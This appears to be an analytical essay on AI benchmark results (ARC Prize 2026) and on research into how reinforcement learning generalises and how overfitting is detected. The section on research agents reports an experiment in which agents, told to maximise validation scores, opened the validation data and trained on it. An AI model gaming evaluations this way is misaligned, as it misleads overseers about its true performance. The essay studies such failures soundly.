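*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Foundation's 2026 competition results, announced on 4 December, and the latest scores for commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra, using the Provider Adapter, became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. With the Standard harness, it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
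| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness, but it is almost certainly an adapter score. If so, GPT-6.2 does slightly better than Fable when each model has its maker's memory system, although Fable does better when they have only their own notes. With the adapter, all three models score so close to the maximum that ARC-AGI-3 can hardly rank them any more.

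Other models score far lower on ARC-AGI-3. In the same list, Gemini 3.8 Flash matches GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1, at 98.5%, but scores 35% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on ARC-style grids may have raised the older scores, which would help explain these gaps. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles do not, and the harness may also have lowered some models' scores. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

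The competition keeps the games more secret, because entries run without internet access and nobody's servers receive them. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score is for hidden tasks.

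*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly placed entry of this kind, an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 on the competition's public leaderboards. Teams can see these scores while they are still working, which makes the scores less trustworthy than the final ranking, so the 75.56% does not establish that the agent outperformed Tufa Labs' entry.

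Memory is again central to the design. It was also the subject of the competition's prize-winning paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

None of the agent's training used the test games, but Frieder trained the weights for one entry in each contest on recordings of the agent's own play. By the Foundation's paper, this would count as preparation for the domain. The rules allow it, so a competition entry's score measures how well it plays new games of a type that its builders had months to prepare for. The leaderboard for commercial models is supposed to test systems that had no such preparation.

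### How far the skill reaches

The ARC Prize Foundation cannot verify that commercial models were not trained on similar games. A company could have trained its model on thousands of invented games in the style of the public ones, either to improve its score or because such games are good practice for agents in general. This training would be less useful than it was for ARC-AGI-2 because the private games have different mechanics, but a model could still have learned habits that suit the whole format, such as testing each key once and checking which objects move.

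Near-perfect scores on secret games are hard to explain by recall. In the offline results, an agent built on a much smaller open model also earned most of the available credit on games that had never left the Foundation's control, which makes recall even harder to accept as an explanation. The successful agents must have some way to work out rules they have not been told.

It is unclear how general that method is. An agent with a perfect score on 55 games could still fail up to about 5% of other games from the same studio. All the games also share features that make learning easier than in most real work. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks, there are at most seven kinds of action, and finishing a level confirms that the agent has understood it. An agent that investigates a failing machine or an unfamiliar company's accounts may get no such confirmation.

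In response, the Foundation is changing the kind of task again. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with problems that require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules.

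## Experiments in which the training problems are known

Nobody outside a company can check whether its model was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. When researchers train a model themselves, they choose the training problems, so they know which test problems that training left out. They can also give the same test before and after training. Since the test is equally difficult both times, any change in the score beyond chance comes from the training.

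Researchers control all of the training data when they train a network from scratch. If they start from an open language model, they control only the training they add, and the model's developer has not fully disclosed the earlier training.

### Procgen: how many levels it takes to learn a game

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games whose levels come from a random generator. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks from scratch to play them. They gave each network the same total amount of play, spread over anywhere from 100 to 100,000 levels of a game, and then tested it on new levels.

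In almost every game, networks trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. This was a mild test, because the new levels came from the same generator and differed only in their seeds.

In many games, adding levels also raised scores on the practice levels. The networks were probably learning things that the levels have in common rather than memorising each one, since 10,000 levels are harder to memorise than 100.

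In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues always presented the levels in the same order and ended the game at the first failure. Most networks learned to get through the first several levels and seemed competent. Shuffling the order showed that these networks had learned almost nothing about the games in general, much like scripts that replay recorded clicks on fixed desktop tasks.

The figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to language models, which have already learned a great deal in pretraining. The small model that Elkoussy and Perez trained on tool calls improved on unfamiliar procedures after only 300 examples.

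### OMEGA: harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on language models in *OMEGA*. OMEGA has 40 templates for mathematics problems, each with a complexity level based on a quantity such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters in a counting problem. In the earlier notation, the level is a function δ(θ) of the template's values. The model is trained on problems with δ(θ) ≤ δ₀, and the test on harder instances uses problems with δ(θ) > δ₀.

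Sun and colleagues' main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. They tested it on harder instances, on problems that combine skills it had been trained on separately, and on problems that look familiar but need a different method.

| Test | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a dodecagon |
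| Combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers, and separately the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| New method | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 each of a, b and c |

In the combined example, the polynomials are x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is their common factor, x² + 1.

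The five-letter problem can be solved by listing cases, one for each possible number of c's. For a general n that becomes unmanageable, and it is easier to subtract the impossible words from the total. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words. Only three of them, each a single letter repeated n times, need more copies of a letter than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Training raised scores on the practised kinds of problem a great deal. How much of the improvement carried over varied widely:

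| Problems | Change on the practised kind | Change on the unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, harder instances | +61 points | +53 points |
| Geometry, harder instances | +31 points | +8 points |
| Matrix rank, new method | +56 points | −30 points |

Nearly all of the improvement in logic carried over to harder puzzles, but in some subjects progress stopped at higher levels. For greatest common divisors, the model solved 3% of level-5 problems both before and after training on levels 1 to 4.

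On combined skills, most gains were 6 points or less, and there was none for common divisors and polynomial roots. Some shortfall is expected because the model can go wrong on either skill, but this doesn't explain why large gains on the separate skills produced almost no gain on the combination. More likely, the combined problems also require an idea that connects the two skills, which a model may lack even if it has both. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill and then the other.

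Scores on the problems that need a new method mostly stayed near zero. The only notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants on which the old method still worked. On the matrix problems, training lowered the model's score on unfamiliar problems from about 70% to about 40%, apparently because practice had led it to apply the familiar method where it no longer suited. A test given only after training would not have revealed this drop, because a score of 40% on hard problems would have looked unremarkable.

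OMEGA tested leading models only up to those of spring 2025, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero as the problems became more complex. Errors that accumulate over longer solutions could explain part of this drop, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

### When practised skills do combine

The same research group got a very different result with programming problems in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller open model, to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem had one complication, such as a moving box or gravity. On problems with two complications, the model's success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%.

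Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can be assembled from parts, one for each complication, whereas OMEGA's combinations require a new step of reasoning. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in model as well as subject, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the explanation is right.

The trained model still scored near zero on special cases, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever. The researchers class these as problems that need a new approach. But a correct simulator should already handle such a ball, so the failures may instead come from errors in the model's programs that ordinary cases did not expose.

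The study also shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a kind of problem it could not solve before. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, based on an old browser game. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed in all 128 attempts at every problem. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. They therefore first gave partial credit for each test case passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, rose suddenly, and reached 100% on 100 new puzzles of the same family. On a harder family, success stayed at zero even with partial credit.

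Whether skills combine may depend on whether the model has seen any combinations before:

- *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports that a model trained from scratch on two operations separately scored 0% on problems needing both, and that reinforcement learning did not help.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the model had earlier studied examples with two parts.
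- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. Accuracy was 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, against 40% after ordinary training, and 78% against 58% for one with 30 billion.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models transferred well to puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and to expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though some lopsided shapes remained difficult. This fits the pattern, because every Countdown puzzle already combines several steps. Benchmark designers who claim to test new combinations should therefore specify whether the training problems included other combinations or only single skills.

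### Problems near to and far from the training data

OMEGA's templates show how a test problem differs from the practice problems. Most collections of problems have no such templates, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured the difference by comparing the problems' text with an embedding model. This is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

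They converted 44,785 problems in this way and grouped them into three clusters. The 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster became the training set. They sorted the rest by distance from it, divided them into five equal groups and drew 80 test problems from each. The table shows how much reinforcement learning on the training set changed each model's score, in percentage points:

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
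|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can harm performance on distant ones. Their evidence that the benefit declines with distance is stronger than their evidence of harm. Five unrelated numbers would come in falling order once in 120 times, and both models show that order, although the two results are not independent because the models share the same test problems. The largest loss is equivalent to three problems out of 80, or 3.75 points. If training changes the outcome on eight of the 80, the standard error is √8/80, or 3.5 points, which is nearly as large as the loss.

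Their paper begins with a different experiment, in which they trained models directly on a benchmark's test questions. With reinforcement learning, training on the test questions instead of the training questions made almost no difference. On MATH, the 7B model's score rose from 68.8% to 74.0% with either set. When they instead trained the model to reproduce the answers, it scored 23.6% after training on the training set and 64.2% after training on the test set. Both scores are lower than before training, but the 40-point gap between them is what memorised answers would produce.

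Chen and colleagues interpret the equal scores after reinforcement learning as a sign that the benchmark can no longer measure generalisation. One would also expect equal scores if the model had learned skills that apply equally well to both sets. In that case the split works properly, but it tests the model only on new problems of the same kind.

The paper's third test replaces a rule of mathematics with a false one. For example, the number of divisors of 12 = 2² × 3¹ is normally (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6. The altered problem tells the model to add the two bracketed sums instead of multiplying them, which gives 5, but the model still answered 6. The trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. Three people checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems cannot explain most of the drop.

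This test, like the swapped arithmetic signs in MATHEMAGIC, measures how well a model can set aside a familiar rule. Chen and colleagues do not report a score on the altered problems for the model before reinforcement learning, so the test cannot show whether that training made it harder for the model to set the rule aside.

### Whether distance between texts measures novelty

The distance between two embeddings mostly reflects topic and wording, which can be a poor guide to how a problem is solved. OMEGA's two letter-counting problems have almost identical wording, but the model needs a new method for the second. Renaming every variable in a Putnam problem changes much of the text but leaves the mathematics the same. A benchmark that ranked these pairs by text distance could easily put them in the wrong order.

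Distance can also be confounded with difficulty. If the farthest group contains more geometry, for example, and the model is weak at geometry, its smaller gain there may have nothing to do with distance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another embedding model might produce different group boundaries. Repeating the experiment with a second embedding model would test this. They could also train on another cluster and test on the same five groups. If distance explains the gains, the problems nearest to the new training set should show the largest ones.

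A better measure would compare the steps that problems require. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this for artificial tasks in which a small model applies several functions in a row. Accuracy on new sequences rose from 0% to about 80% as the training and test sets shared more groups of equivalent sequences. Making this comparison requires knowing the structure of every problem. Unlike a template's author, someone who collects problems from the web usually doesn't know this.

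When the structure of the problems is known, researchers can also check whether a high average hides poor results on some types of question. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) examined a test of invented mini-languages. Two networks were right more than 99% of the time on the easiest types of question, but only 74.0% and 48.9% on one of the harder types. The overall score looked high because four easy categories made up 74% of the questions.

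### Research agents that keep checking their score

Overfitting can also happen while an agent works. A research agent that develops a machine-learning model typically changes the code, trains the model, checks its score on a validation set and tries again. After dozens of rounds, the highest-scoring model may be one that happens to suit those validation problems.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* explains why this often does little harm. Suppose the validation set has n problems. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). An agent that picks the best of many models has more opportunities for a lucky score. But if it could only have ended up with one of M models, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that chance to δ gives

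ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

M appears only inside a logarithm, so even millions of possible outcomes have little effect if n is large. If a short message can describe what the agent learned from the validation set, M is at most the number of such messages.

The researchers tested this with Claude agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. After an agent had developed a model, a second agent described the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent received only this description and the training data, and rebuilt the model. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's validation score was within 5% of the original's or higher. With an empty description, the third agent's model did only about as well as the first agent's initial attempt, so the short descriptions contained useful information.

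In another experiment, the validation system told the agent only whether each new model beat its previous best. Agents did as well with these yes-or-no answers as with exact scores. Here M is easy to count. The first model always counts as an improvement, so with 50 attempts and seven improvements there are 49!/(6! × 43!), or about 14 million, possible sequences of answers. At 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the formula gives:

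| Validation problems | Largest likely error |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 15 points |
| 89, as in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 35 points |

The smallest validation set in these experiments had 5,000 examples. Most agent benchmarks have at most a few hundred tasks, so the guarantee is nearly useless for them. Actual overfitting may still be much smaller than the limit, but the guarantee does not rule out a large amount.

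To test whether the method detects overfitting, the researchers deliberately induced it. They told agents to do whatever it took to maximise the validation score and let them open the validation data, and the agents trained their models on that data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate hold-out data. A fresh agent given a 128-token description failed to reproduce the validation score in all 38, and in only six of the other 64. The method therefore did well on blatant overfitting, but subtler forms may be harder to catch.

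If the language model memorised the validation data before the experiment, a few words could be enough to recall it, and the number of messages would no longer limit how much information the agent has. The researchers saw no sign of this, but only newly collected data would rule it out.

The argument also applies only to new problems of the same kind. A description too short to contain 500 answers can still contain a rule that works throughout one benchmark and nowhere else, such as "take the top row".

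### From small models to frontier models

OMEGA and *Rethinking RL Evaluation* both start from Qwen2.5 models, whose earlier training is only partly known. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each of 500 problems from MATH. It completed 21% of the problems word for word, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH problems before.

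This can distort the apparent effect of training. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5 improved on those 500 problems even when Wu and colleagues rewarded its answers at random. They attribute this to better recall of memorised solutions. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Chen and colleagues' finding about training on test questions is less likely to be distorted in this way, because they also found it with Llama. OMEGA's generated problems are probably new to Qwen, but standard methods such as factorising polynomials are not.

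For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a very small model, with 100 million parameters, entirely on generated arithmetic problems, so its training problems were known. Its initial training covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then enabled it to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 128 attempts, including some with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems it could already solve, or on ones far beyond its ability, brought little or no such gain.

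The researchers also tested transfer to problems with the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When 0.1% or less of the initial training data used the new setting, later reinforcement learning did not help the model there. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems. This may explain why studies of reinforcement learning disagree so much. A small difference in the initial data can change the result, and for most models nobody outside the company that trained them can see those data.

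The numbers from these experiments do not carry over to frontier models. OMEGA's near-zero scores on problems that need a new method come from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 practice problems, so they are not evidence that the strongest models of 2026, which have solved open problems in mathematics, cannot find new methods. But the experiments do reveal an error that is also possible when testing frontier models. A model can improve greatly on new problems of a kind it has practised while gaining nothing, or getting worse, on problems that only look similar, and a benchmark that does not test those separately will miss this.

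Developers of frontier models could run part of such an experiment by agreeing with outside researchers, before training, to leave certain families of generated problems out of the training data. The researchers could then test the finished model on those families. An invented puzzle language, like the one for sorting robots, would suit this well.
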